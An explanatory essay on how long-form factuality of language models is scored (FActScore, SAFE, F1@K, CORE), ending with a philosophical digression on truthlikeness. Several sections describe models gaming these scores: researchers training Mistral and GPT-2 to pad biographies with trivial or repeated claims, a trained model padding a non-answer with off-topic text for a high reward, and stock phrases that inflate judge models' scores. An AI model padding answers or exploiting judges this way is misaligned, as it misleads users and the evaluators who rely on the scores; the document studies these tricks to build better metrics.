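ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls by about half, from 15.8 points to 7.7, when refusals count as zero instead of being left out of the average.

Leaving refusals out of the average rewards a model for declining hard prompts. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. A model with those rates and an equal number of prompts about each group would average 48%, but it could raise that to 80% by declining to write about the obscure people. Counting refusals as zero has the opposite fault, because an honest "I don't know" then scores no better than an entirely false biography.

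Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific information, which makes it easier to agree on whether the evidence supports a claim. It was reasonable to expect specific biographies from the models of 2023, which nobody had trained on the score. That assumption is less safe for a model whose training can reward vagueness.

### When one more claim pays

Suppose an answer has *S* true claims among *T*, and the model is considering another claim that has a probability *p* of being true. Adding it changes expected precision from *S*/*T* to (*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 1). The new figure is higher exactly when

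*p* > *S*/*T*

So adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. Answer A has a precision of 0.80, so adding a claim with a 79% chance of being true would lower its expected precision, however much a reader might want to know it.

The cutoff in Levi's rule, *q*/*n*, didn't depend on what else the guess contained, but precision's cutoff is the average probability of the claims in the answer, so it rises each time a weak claim is dropped. Suppose a model could make four claims about Helen Marsh, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Stating all four gives an expected precision of 0.86. Dropping the weakest raises the average to 0.95, which leaves the 0.90 claim below average. Dropping that one raises the average to 0.97, and now the 0.95 claim is below average too. This continues until only the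 most probable claim is left, or several if they are tied. Making a claim less specific also raises expected precision, because the claim is then more likely to be true.

Precision can also hide large differences between models that were not trained to exploit it. When Min and colleagues used an automated version of their score on 500 new biographies per model, Alpaca 65B had a precision of 55.6% and Vicuna 13B had 46.6%. But Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 51, so Alpaca's biographies contained about 10 supported claims and Vicuna's about 24. Vicuna declined nearly a quarter of the prompts, but even counting those as zero, it averaged about 18 supported claims per prompt.

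The percentages depend a good deal on the checker. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the tool with openly available models and rescored ten of the same systems. All ten scores dropped, with GPT-4's falling from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the ranking did not change. A FActScore is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same checker than for estimating how much of an answer is true.

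### A penalty for very short answers

The definition that Min and colleagues published has no penalty for brevity. The software that Min (2023) released with it does have one, switched on by default. If an answer has *n* claims and *n* is 10 or less, the program multiplies its precision by

exp(1 − 10/*n*)

With ten claims the factor is 1, so the score doesn't change. With eight it is 0.78, with five it is 0.37, and with one it is about 0.0001. Ten claims is roughly two sentences, and Min expected the penalty to affect the ranking of systems only if some of them consistently gave very short answers. A user can change the 10 or turn the penalty off, and the program also returns the score without it. Two published FActScores may therefore differ because only one includes the penalty.

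Answer C has only five claims, all true, so the penalty lowers its score from 1.00 to 0.368, well below the 0.80 of Answer A and the 0.975 of Answer B. But the penalty depends on the total number of claims, true or false. If Answer C added five false claims, its precision would fall to 0.50, but the penalty would disappear and its score would rise from 0.368 to 0.50. In any answer with at least one true claim, each added claim raises the score until there are ten, even if the model is certain that the claim is false. After the tenth claim the cutoff *S*/*T* applies again, and an answer with ten safe claims would score 1.00.

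### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher target and counted only true claims towards it. Their paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced the checker SAFE, a score called F1@K, and LongFact, a set of about 2,000 prompts that a language model wrote from a list of topics.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAFE checks each claim. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, discards it if it is irrelevant to the prompt, and otherwise writes and runs Google searches, five by default. It then decides whether the results support the claim. Irrelevant claims therefore don't count in *T*, though they do in FActScore. With the human verdicts on the Ylona Garcia sentence, leaving them out would raise precision from 4/8 to 4/6.

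Zhao and colleagues had three people use the whole internet to check 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of the claims. FActScore agreed on 70%, largely because it looks at a single Wikipedia page. SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when it ran one step at a time. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, tries Wikipedia before Google. It agreed with people on 89% of the claims and took seven minutes.

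A score that includes coverage needs some idea of how much an answer should contain. For most requests nobody can list every claim that an ideal answer would make, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, and Wei and colleagues therefore used a number instead of a list. In the notation of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, *K* is the number of supported facts that a user wants, and coverage is

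min(*S*/*K*, 1)

An answer with *K*/2 true claims has a coverage of 0.5, and one with *K* or more has a coverage of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is twice their product divided by their sum. An answer with no true claims scores 0.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an answer can't make up for poor coverage with perfect precision. With *K* at 32, Answer C has a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 5/32, or 0.156. Their ordinary average is 0.578, while their harmonic mean is 0.270. The table compares the scores for all three answers.

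| | Precision | FActScore program, with penalty | F1@K, *K* = 32 | F1@K, *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (detailed) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.615 |
| Answer B (vague) | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.750 |
| Answer C (minimal) | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.270 | 0.145 |

The target penalizes the minimal answer but not the vague one. Changing *K* would not help, because Answer B has as many claims as Answer A and more of them are true. F1@K measures how informative an answer is by counting its true claims, which works only if the claims are about equally informative. Vague claims such as "Marsh had teachers who influenced her" and trivial claims count as much toward the target of 32 as the subject of her doctorate.

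The target corrects the comparison between Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca 65B has higher precision than Vicuna 13B, but applying the formula to their average numbers of claims gives a rough F1@32 of 0.39 for Alpaca and 0.57 for Vicuna.

### Guessing below the target

While an answer has fewer than *K* true claims, its coverage is *S*/*K*, and the formula simplifies:

F1@K = 2 · (*S*/*T*) · (*S*/*K*) / (*S*/*T* + *S*/*K*) = 2*S*/(*T* + *K*)

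Adding a claim with probability *p* changes the expected score to 2(*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 1 + *K*). This is an improvement if

*p* > *S*/(*T* + *K*)

The right-hand side is half the current score. If an answer has 16 true claims out of 20 and *K* is 32, its score is 32/52, or 0.615. Adding another claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a 30.8% chance of being true. A model scored on F1@32 should therefore add a claim with a 31% chance of being true, while a model scored on precision should add only claims with more than an 80% chance.

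No score can exceed 1, so the cutoff below the target is never more than one half. Any claim that is more likely true than false is therefore worth adding, and usually so are some that are more likely false. In the example, the gain from a true claim is more than twice the loss from a false one. That ratio depends only on *S*, *T* and *K*, so it would be the same for a list of a footballer's clubs as for a list of drug interactions.

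Under F1@K, the cutoff is lowest for a model with no knowledge of the topic. An answer with no true claims scores 0, so adding any claim that might be true raises the expected score, and refusing to answer never scores better than guessing. FActScore, by contrast, can reward a model for declining too often.

Once the answer has *K* true claims, coverage stays at 1 and the score depends only on precision. The cutoff goes back to about *S*/*T*, so omitting claims that are less certain than the rest again raises the expected score. Capable models can easily reach *K* true claims. GPT-4's biographies in 2023 averaged 61 claims, of which about 44 had support, so F1@32 depended only on precision for a typical biography.

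An invented case shows how much depends on *K*. Suppose a model could make 10 claims about Marsh that it is certain of, 20 with a 70% chance of being true, and 40 with a 40% chance. The scores below use the expected number of true claims.

| Claims stated | Total | Expected true | Precision | F1@32 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the certain ones | 10 | 10 | **1.00** | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Also those at 70% | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.51 |
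| Also those at 40% | 70 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | **0.60** |

Each score favours a different answer, although the model's knowledge is the same in every row. Raising *K* from 32 to 64 makes it worthwhile to state all 40 doubtful claims, which adds 16 true claims and 24 false ones.

### Who chooses *K*

Li and colleagues describe *K* as the number of facts a user wants, but the researchers running a test choose it, and they use one value for a whole collection of prompts. Li and colleagues used 64 for LongFact and 32 for LongWiki, a task that asks for long answers based on Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (May 2026) still used 32 for LongWiki. *FactReasoner* (2025) defines *K* slightly differently, as the number of supported claims an answer needs for full coverage. The two definitions could easily give different numbers, and under either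 one the right number probably varies by prompt.

A fixed target works badly when a subject has either too few known facts or far more than the target. If the records contain only 15 facts about Marsh, a biography that states all 15 without mistakes gets an F1@32 of just 30/47, or 0.64. The model could still improve its expected score by inventing plausible details with a one-in-three chance of being right. For someone like Mary I of England, who has thousands of recorded facts, the model can state 32 of the safest and stop.

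VeriScore, a later checker, replaced the fixed number with the median number of claims extracted from answers to each set of prompts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls this "semi-arbitrary" and objects that the median isn't a true upper limit on how many claims an answer should make. Without a cap, coverage could exceed 1. A median also makes the target depend on which answers the researchers collected, so including some long-winded models would lower the other models' coverage. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* instead reports the number of supported claims, which avoids choosing *K* but gives readers no rule for trading precision against that number.

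In one setting, *K* isn't arbitrary. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* gives the model a list of claims and tells it to write a text that includes all of them and nothing else. The researchers set *K* to the length of the list and count how many of the listed claims appear in the text, so a true claim that isn't on the list doesn't raise the score. This works because the request defines a complete answer, unlike a request for a biography.

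### Why longer answers are less precise

Both derivations assume that a model's next claim is usually less certain than its earlier ones. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies. They suggested that this happens because the facts that appear early, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in the model's training data, and because one error leads to another.

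Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

They then used the biographies to test three explanations. To see whether errors cause more errors, they altered the opening sentence and let the model continue. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The changes cut the precision of the opening sentences from 97% to 83%, but the rest of the text was no worse, with a precision of 91.2% compared with 90.8% without the changes. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect disappeared after that.

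GPT-4o's precision barely changed when the researchers tested whether it loses accuracy as the preceding text grows. They had it write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on their early life, and varied the length of the earlier section. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400. When the earlier section covered personal life, precision rose slightly.

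The remaining possibility was that the model runs out of facts it is sure of. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two, and balanced the prompts so that each topic received the same number of words overall. Splitting raised precision for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and personal life, precision rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Since the texts were the same length, the difference depended on how much the model had to write about each topic. This is good evidence for what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, and it fits Min and colleagues' first suggestion better than their second.

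The evidence comes from only one model, GPT-4o, and nobody directly observed what it knew. Part of the decline could come from the checker, BAFE, which may reject more true claims when they are obscure. BAFE disagreed with people on about 11% of claims, whereas precision in the biographies fell by only four points.

If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the claims in the 400 extra words of the longest biographies, compared with the shortest, must have had a precision of about 89.5%. That is below 94.5%, so the longer biography scores worse on precision, although roughly nine in ten of its additional claims had support. F1@K would reward those claims until the answer reached its target and then penalise them. Anyone comparing two models on precision should at least check that their answers are about the same length.

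### Benchmarks and published figures

On LongFact, precision no longer separates the leading models well. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passages retrieved for each prompt, and people checked the claims in 100 sentences from each model. Most of the models had a precision above 90%. F1@K separates such models even less. A model with 90% precision that reaches its target number of true claims scores 0.947, so the last ten points of precision add only about five points to F1@K.

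Some of LongFact's prompts are also faulty, since nobody checked them by hand. One asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. Another asks "Who is Emilia Chico?", although no well-known person has that name. The right response is to point out the problem, but under F1@K an invented biography with one detail that happens to be true could score higher. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate task for this, with questions about things that don't exist, where the model should decline to answer. Its long-answer task, LongWiki, draws on Wikipedia pages that a model has probably seen in training.

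Chen and colleagues wrote a harder set of 10,156 prompts, which people checked and edited. Precision was about 75% on the full set and 60% on the 421 hardest prompts. The second figure is low partly because the researchers picked prompts on which Claude and GPT models had got only about half their claims right. The answers were no longer than on LongFact, so length doesn't explain the drop. In all these tests, the models were instructed to include as many specific details as possible, such as names, dates and numbers. This is a sensible guard against vague answers, but it works only if the models follow the instruction, because the score doesn't measure how specific the claims are.

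Min and colleagues recommended publishing the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside precision. Companies have followed this advice only in part. The two figures in OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 are both error rates, which don't show how much the model wrote. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave the number of correct claims per response, so readers can apply any target. With 5.9 correct claims for gpt-5-main and 6.8 for the more error-prone GPT-4o, gpt-5-main has the higher F1@K if *K* is 6 or less, and GPT-4o does if *K* is 7 or more. Both would score below 0.35 with *K* at 32, because that target suits biographies and is far too high for ordinary chat.

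## Trivial and repeated claims, and a filter against them

Padding can raise both precision and F1@K, whether it states things that are true of almost anyone or repeats one safe fact many times. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write such padding and built a filter that removes it before a checker scores the answer.

### Training models to write filler

A prompt can inflate FActScore by asking for trivial and repeated claims. An ordinary ChatGPT biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%, but when the prompt asked for obvious facts about him, repeated in different words, the score was 100%.

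That prompt openly requests bad writing, so Jiang and colleagues also trained models to write this way when asked for a normal biography. They wrote sample texts about five people and used them to get Mistral 7B, a small open model, to produce many more. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the results. One version of each model learned to write trivial text from samples saying that the photographer Toyoko Tokiwa "draws breath", "has weight" and "has a reputation". The other version learned to repeat itself from samples such as twenty differently worded sentences about Kalki Koechlin's Indian nationality or origins. The researchers also wanted this version to list the alternatives when it was unsure of a fact.

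On a test set of 112 people, Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, its trivial ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 reached 82.2% with trivial text but only 35.4% with repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues suspect its repetitive score is low because a model must know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Trivial text requires no such knowledge, so a very weak model can outscore a better one that writes normal biographies.

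Filler can also hide errors. In another experiment, the researchers extracted the supported claims from normal biographies, gave each a 50% chance of being rewritten as false, and had GPT-4o merge the claims back into readable text. The average score fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding sentences from the model trained on trivial text raised the score without removing any of the errors. It reached 54.2% with six extra sentences, slightly above the score of the original biographies, and 57.0% with ten. Adding ten repetitive sentences instead raised it to 56.2%. On entertainment topics, where the original answers scored 81.5%, the corrupted ones needed between 40 and 50 trivial sentences to exceed that score.

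### How the filter works

CORE runs after an answer is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It needs a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, which a person or a language model can write. For biographies, the list has nine entries, including "X is a person", "X breathes", "X has some abilities" and "somebody knows X".

The program then gives each claim a weight equal to its surprise, which is how unexpected the claim is to someone who knows only what is on the list:

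weight of claim *c* = −log P(*c* | list)

A claim has a weight of 0 if the list makes it certain, and the weight grows as the claim becomes less probable. The probabilities come from a language model trained to estimate how probable one sentence makes another. In practice, the model compares the claim with each entry separately, and the program uses the lowest resulting weight. A claim that follows from any entry gets a weight just below zero, so the program drops it. The researchers can also set a claim's weight to zero if its source sentence isn't relevant to the request.

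Next, another model looks for pairs in which one claim entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The program may keep only one claim from each such pair. If *x* is 1 for a claim that it keeps and 0 for a claim that it drops, the task is to

maximise the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* entails claim *j* or the reverse

This is an integer programming problem, which standard software can solve. A further condition guards against badly split sentences by requiring a fixed share of the kept claims to follow from their source sentences.

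Suppose a checker splits part of a biography of Helen Marsh into five claims. The probabilities here are invented.

| Claim | Probability given the list | Surprise | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh was a person | 1 | 0 | no |
| Marsh was a scientist | 0.01 | 4.6 | no |
| Marsh was a marine biologist | 0.0005 | 7.6 | yes |
| Marsh was born in England | 0.10 | 2.3 | no |
| Marsh was born in London | 0.02 | 3.9 | yes |

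"Marine biologist" entails "scientist" and "London" entails "England", so the program keeps only the more surprising claim of each pair. Without the weights, it would keep as many claims as possible and choose arbitrarily within each pair.

The checker now verifies only the two remaining claims, and the score is the share it can support. If Marsh was actually born in Leeds, plain precision is 4/5, because the three vaguer claims are still true. With the filter, it is 1/2. An ordinary biography can therefore lose points even if it contains no padding, because the true but vaguer claims that accompany a wrong detail no longer count.

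### Heads and tails

Jiang and colleagues use a coin flip to show how the weights can defeat another trick, asserting every possible answer. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, a checker that splits this into two claims will find one of them true, for a precision of 50%.

Suppose the list of claims also includes the unsplit statement, "the coin landed heads and tails". It entails both "heads" and "tails", so the program must keep either the unsplit statement alone or the two separate claims. The separate claims each have probability 1/2 and surprise 0.69, for a total of 1.39. The unsplit statement is impossible, so its surprise is infinite in theory, and in practice it exceeds 1.39 as long as the model gives the statement a probability below 1/4. The program then keeps the unsplit statement, the checker rejects it, and the answer scores 0.

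More generally, if a claim *c*₁ splits into *c*₂ and *c*₃, the program keeps it whole whenever

P(*c*₁) < P(*c*₂) · P(*c*₃)

The two sides are equal when the claims are unrelated, and the left side is 0 when they are incompatible, so the rule identifies combinations that cannot be true.

This works only if the splitter produces the combined claim. If one sentence of a biography says Marsh was born in London and another says Leeds, a splitter that handles each sentence separately will never produce "London and Leeds". Neither claim entails the other, so the program keeps both and the model gets half credit. To catch this, the program would need a rule for contradictory claims, but its only rule about pairs of claims concerns entailment.

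### Scores with the filter

Jiang and colleagues tested CORE with several checkers in four domains. Each cell in the table gives the percentage precision without the filter and then with it.

| Domain and checker | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
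| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

With the filter, normal answers score highest in every row. The margin was smallest in a further test on biographies, which split sentences more finely. Normal answers scored 48.3% in that test and Mistral's trivial ones 43.6%. The filter also limited how much padding helped the corrupted biographies. Adding ten trivial sentences raised their score only from 41.0% to 42.2%, while the originals scored 49.6%.

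The score for normal medical answers fell by 12 points, from 83.4% to 71.3%, compared with less than 5 points in every other row of the table. An answer with no claims left after filtering apparently scores 0, so the fall would follow if about one medical answer in seven lost all its claims. It would also follow if the filter removed about 40% of the claims from every answer and all the removed claims were true. Medical answers may contain more platitudes than biographies do, or the filter may mistake useful general knowledge for platitudes. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the filter on medical advice.

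The attack was also easy for the filter to catch, because the sample texts used to train the trivial models contain sentences such as "Somebody knows Emmett Skilton" and "Adil Rami has certain abilities", which are nearly identical to entries on the filter's list. A model trained against the filtered score would probably learn filler that isn't on the list.

Evidence from ordinary answers is weaker. One annotator rated 40 of Mistral's normal answers for repetitiveness and triviality. The filter had removed many claims from half of them and few from the rest. The heavily filtered answers averaged 2.85 for repetitiveness, compared with 2.80 for the others, and 1.70 for triviality, compared with 1.50. Jiang and colleagues treat this as evidence for the filter, but the differences are tiny for groups of 20.

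### What the filter doesn't fix

The filtered score is still a ratio, so an answer with only a few safe facts can get a perfect score. Suppose the filter keeps all the claims in Answers A and C but removes 37 of the 39 true claims in the vague Answer B. Answer B is left with two true claims and one false one, so its precision falls from 0.975 to 0.67. Answer A still scores 0.80, and the minimal Answer C still scores 1.00.

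A claim that the filter removes cannot change the score, so padding no longer raises it. For any other new claim, the cutoff is the same as for plain precision, so the score still rewards leaving out doubtful claims.

The filter also does little to reward specific claims. Surprise determines which claims the checker counts, but every counted claim has the same weight. If a model is 60% sure that Marsh was born in London and 99% sure that she was born in England, "England" is still the better choice, as it was under plain precision. The filter compares claims only within one answer, so if the answer never mentions London, there is nothing more specific for the filter to select over "England".

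Combining the filter with a target would deal with the minimal answer. If only filtered claims count, F1@32 is 0.889 for Answer A, 0.270 for Answer C and 0.114 for Answer B, which is probably how most readers would rank them. The combination would still not reward a more specific claim over a vaguer one, such as "London" over "England".

The method also depends on the models that estimate surprise and entailment. Jiang and colleagues tried three entailment models, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or better. This agreement is reassuring, but the three models were trained on largely the same datasets and may make the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their filter isn't guaranteed to stop every kind of text written to inflate the score.

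### Stock phrases that fool the judge

Filler raises FActScore because each added true claim lowers the proportion of false ones. A phrase that states no fact can also raise a score if it influences the judging model. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six tools that estimate whether a summary is consistent with its source document, and inflated the scores of most of them with such phrases.

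They looked for word pairs typical of the highest-scoring summaries and from these chose the phrase "the document discusses". Four of the six tools scored this phrase alone, which isn't a complete sentence, more than 0.2 higher than real summaries. Adding a stock phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones.

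In one example, which the researchers picked for its effect, a summary stated that the PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013. AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts, gave it 0.33. Adding a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document raised the score to 0.76.

A prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to rate a summary's consistency with the document resisted these phrases best, but the model sometimes relied on its training instead of the text it was given. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the altered document and one that was true but unsupported. It rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate and the unsupported summary was false.

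Most of these tools date from before 2025, and they score summaries rather than long answers. But checkers that split answers into claims also credit text that makes no claim. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. In the hand check of 300 claims, both annotators judged that 24 weren't claims.

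### Relevance, importance and duplicates

CORE's list of obvious statements is a poor guard against off-topic filler. One of the models that Amatya and colleagues trained was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. The factuality part of the training reward for this response was 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. The statements about garden designers don't follow from "Diego Suarez is a person", so a filter based on surprise might well keep them, but a relevance check should catch them.

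Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. This lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual requests, for every model that wrote long answers. Those figures overstate the problem because the filter also removed relevant claims. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant.

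Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on CORE, go further in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* by grading relevant claims by importance. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then write two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false. One question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The correct answer is the Apache, and the false version began by calling him a Sioux but kept the rest of the paragraph.

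For questions with a single answer, FActScore fell only from 82.6% for the original answers to 76.6% when the key fact was wrong, because the error was just one of about 22 claims. Wanner and colleagues then had a model label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important". Precision for the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Trivial remarks such as "X is a song" tend to be labelled "less important", so adding them shouldn't raise this score.

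The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where falsifying the key fact lowered precision for the vital claims only from 82.7% to 75.4%. Wanner and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Removing the key fact instead of falsifying it barely changed precision, with or without the labels, because precision measures only the claims an answer contains.

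*Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea in training. Its method, FORK, rewards an answer for covering the points on a list and adds a precision term that requires each part of the answer to be both correct and necessary. A true remark about garden designers would fail because it is unnecessary.

Other recent tools deal only with repetition. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of AI agents that search the web, instructs a model to delete duplicates across the whole document, including claims that another claim fully covers. This is close to CORE's entailment rule, without the weights. *CREDENCE* (2026) measures how similar two claims are and treats them as distinct if they score below 0.92. That is simpler, but similarity differs from entailment: "Marsh was born in London" and "Marsh was born in Leeds" are similar but make different claims, while "Marsh was a marine biologist" makes "Marsh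 worked in science" redundant despite the different wording.

Repetition can also come from the step that splits an answer into claims. Jiang and colleagues split Mistral's normal description of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, into 80 claims. They included "The Sentinelese are a group of people", "The Sentinelese is a group of people" and "The Sentinelese are a people", none of which was a sentence in the original. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses this by grading the splitter, which gets no credit for uniqueness if any of its claims rephrases another.

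## How the count depends on splitting an answer into claims

Even without duplicates, the number of claims in an answer depends on how finely it is split. "Alfred Hitchcock died on 29 April 1980 in Bel-Air, California" could count as one claim, two, or six (the death, day, month, year, neighbourhood and state). The split affects both precision and F1@K. Philosophers had a similar problem in the 1970s when they tried to measure how close a false theory is to the truth by counting what it gets right and wrong.

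### Nearer to the truth

The solar system has eight planets. The answer "nine" is wrong, but much less wrong than "nine billion". It even seems better than "zero or more", which is true but useless. Philosophers use the word "truthlikeness" for how close a claim is to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that they need the idea because most scientific theories have turned out to be false. If science has still progressed, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others.

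Popper, who preferred bold theories, offered the first definition of nearness to the truth. A theory's consequences are all the statements that follow from it, some of which may be true and others false. Theory *A* is nearer to the truth than theory *B* if it has more true consequences without any extra false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. "More" means that *A* has all of *B*'s and at least one other.

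This definition works for true theories. They have no false consequences, so a true theory that implies more than another is nearer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof in two steps. In both steps, *A* and *B* are false theories, and *f* is some false consequence of *A*.

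1. Suppose *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks. Then "*a* and *f*" also follows from *A*, and it is false because *f* is false. It doesn't follow from *B*, because then *a* would too. So *A* also has a false consequence that *B* lacks.
2. Suppose *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks. In standard logic, "if *f* then *g*" is true whenever *f* is false, and it follows from *B* because *g* does. It doesn't follow from *A*, because *A* implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So *B* also has a true consequence that *A* lacks.

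The first step means that adding a true consequence to a false theory always adds a false one too, and the second means that removing a false consequence always removes a true one. For example, if a biography wrongly states that Helen Marsh led a survey, adding the true claim that she was born in London also adds the false consequence "Marsh was born in London and led a survey".

A false theory that says more always has more true consequences, so counting only those, as Popper was tempted to do, would make "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" nearer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Other philosophers blamed counting the same content more than once. They proposed counting only relevant consequences, such as basic statements and their negations, much as a factuality checker counts atomic claims. Their proposal requires a way to tell which statements are basic.

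### Miller's weather example

Tichý suggested comparing forecasts by the number of basic features they get right. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one error, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. A false forecast can also beat a true but empty one, which rules out none of the eight possible combinations. "Hot, rainy and still" is one error from the truth, while the eight combinations are on average 1.5 errors away.

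Miller objected that the number of errors depends on the vocabulary. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary can describe all the same weather.

| | Usual vocabulary | Errors | New vocabulary | Errors |
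|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | – | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | – |
| First forecast | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecast | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

In the usual vocabulary, the first forecast has a precision of 2/3 and the second has 0. In the new vocabulary, the scores swap.

Logic alone doesn't favour either set of words. The new words are compounds of the old ones, but someone who grew up with the new vocabulary could define "rainy" as a compound too: "hot and Minnesotan, or else cold and not Minnesotan".

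One reply is that some predicates are privileged because they pick out real divisions in nature. "Hot" and "rainy" would be among them, or at least come closer than "Minnesotan". The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which properties are genuine. Some worry that nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth until science has done so. Defenders answer that we may have evidence about which properties are genuine, such as which ones enter into causes and effects. We could then weight each candidate vocabulary by the probability that it picks out the real divisions.

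Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the usual vocabulary, the actual weather and the first forecast are neighbours because they differ in one respect, but their supposed translations into the new vocabulary differ in three. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, some of the translations must describe different possibilities from the originals. This removes the contradiction but has an unwelcome consequence: two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence in their own vocabularies, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that anyone who wants to avoid this must accept that some vocabularies are better than others.

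### One sentence, two lists

A factuality checker can appeal to privileged predicates more easily than a metaphysician can, because a score meant for readers can use the words readers use. Readers ask whether it will rain, not whether it will be Minnesotan. Miller's example is therefore no evidence that real factuality scores are arbitrary. But ordinary vocabulary doesn't determine how finely to divide a sentence. Suppose an answer states, "Marsh, a marine biologist born in London, led a survey of the Thames estuary in 1956." She never led a survey, but the rest is true.

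| Correct part split finely | Verdict | Wrong part split finely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh was a marine biologist | true | Marsh was a marine biologist born in London | true |
| Marsh was born in London | true | Marsh led a survey | false |
| Marsh led a survey of the Thames estuary in 1956 | false | The survey Marsh led was of the Thames estuary | false |
| | | The survey Marsh led was in 1956 | false |
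| **Precision** | **2/3** | **Precision** | **1/4** |

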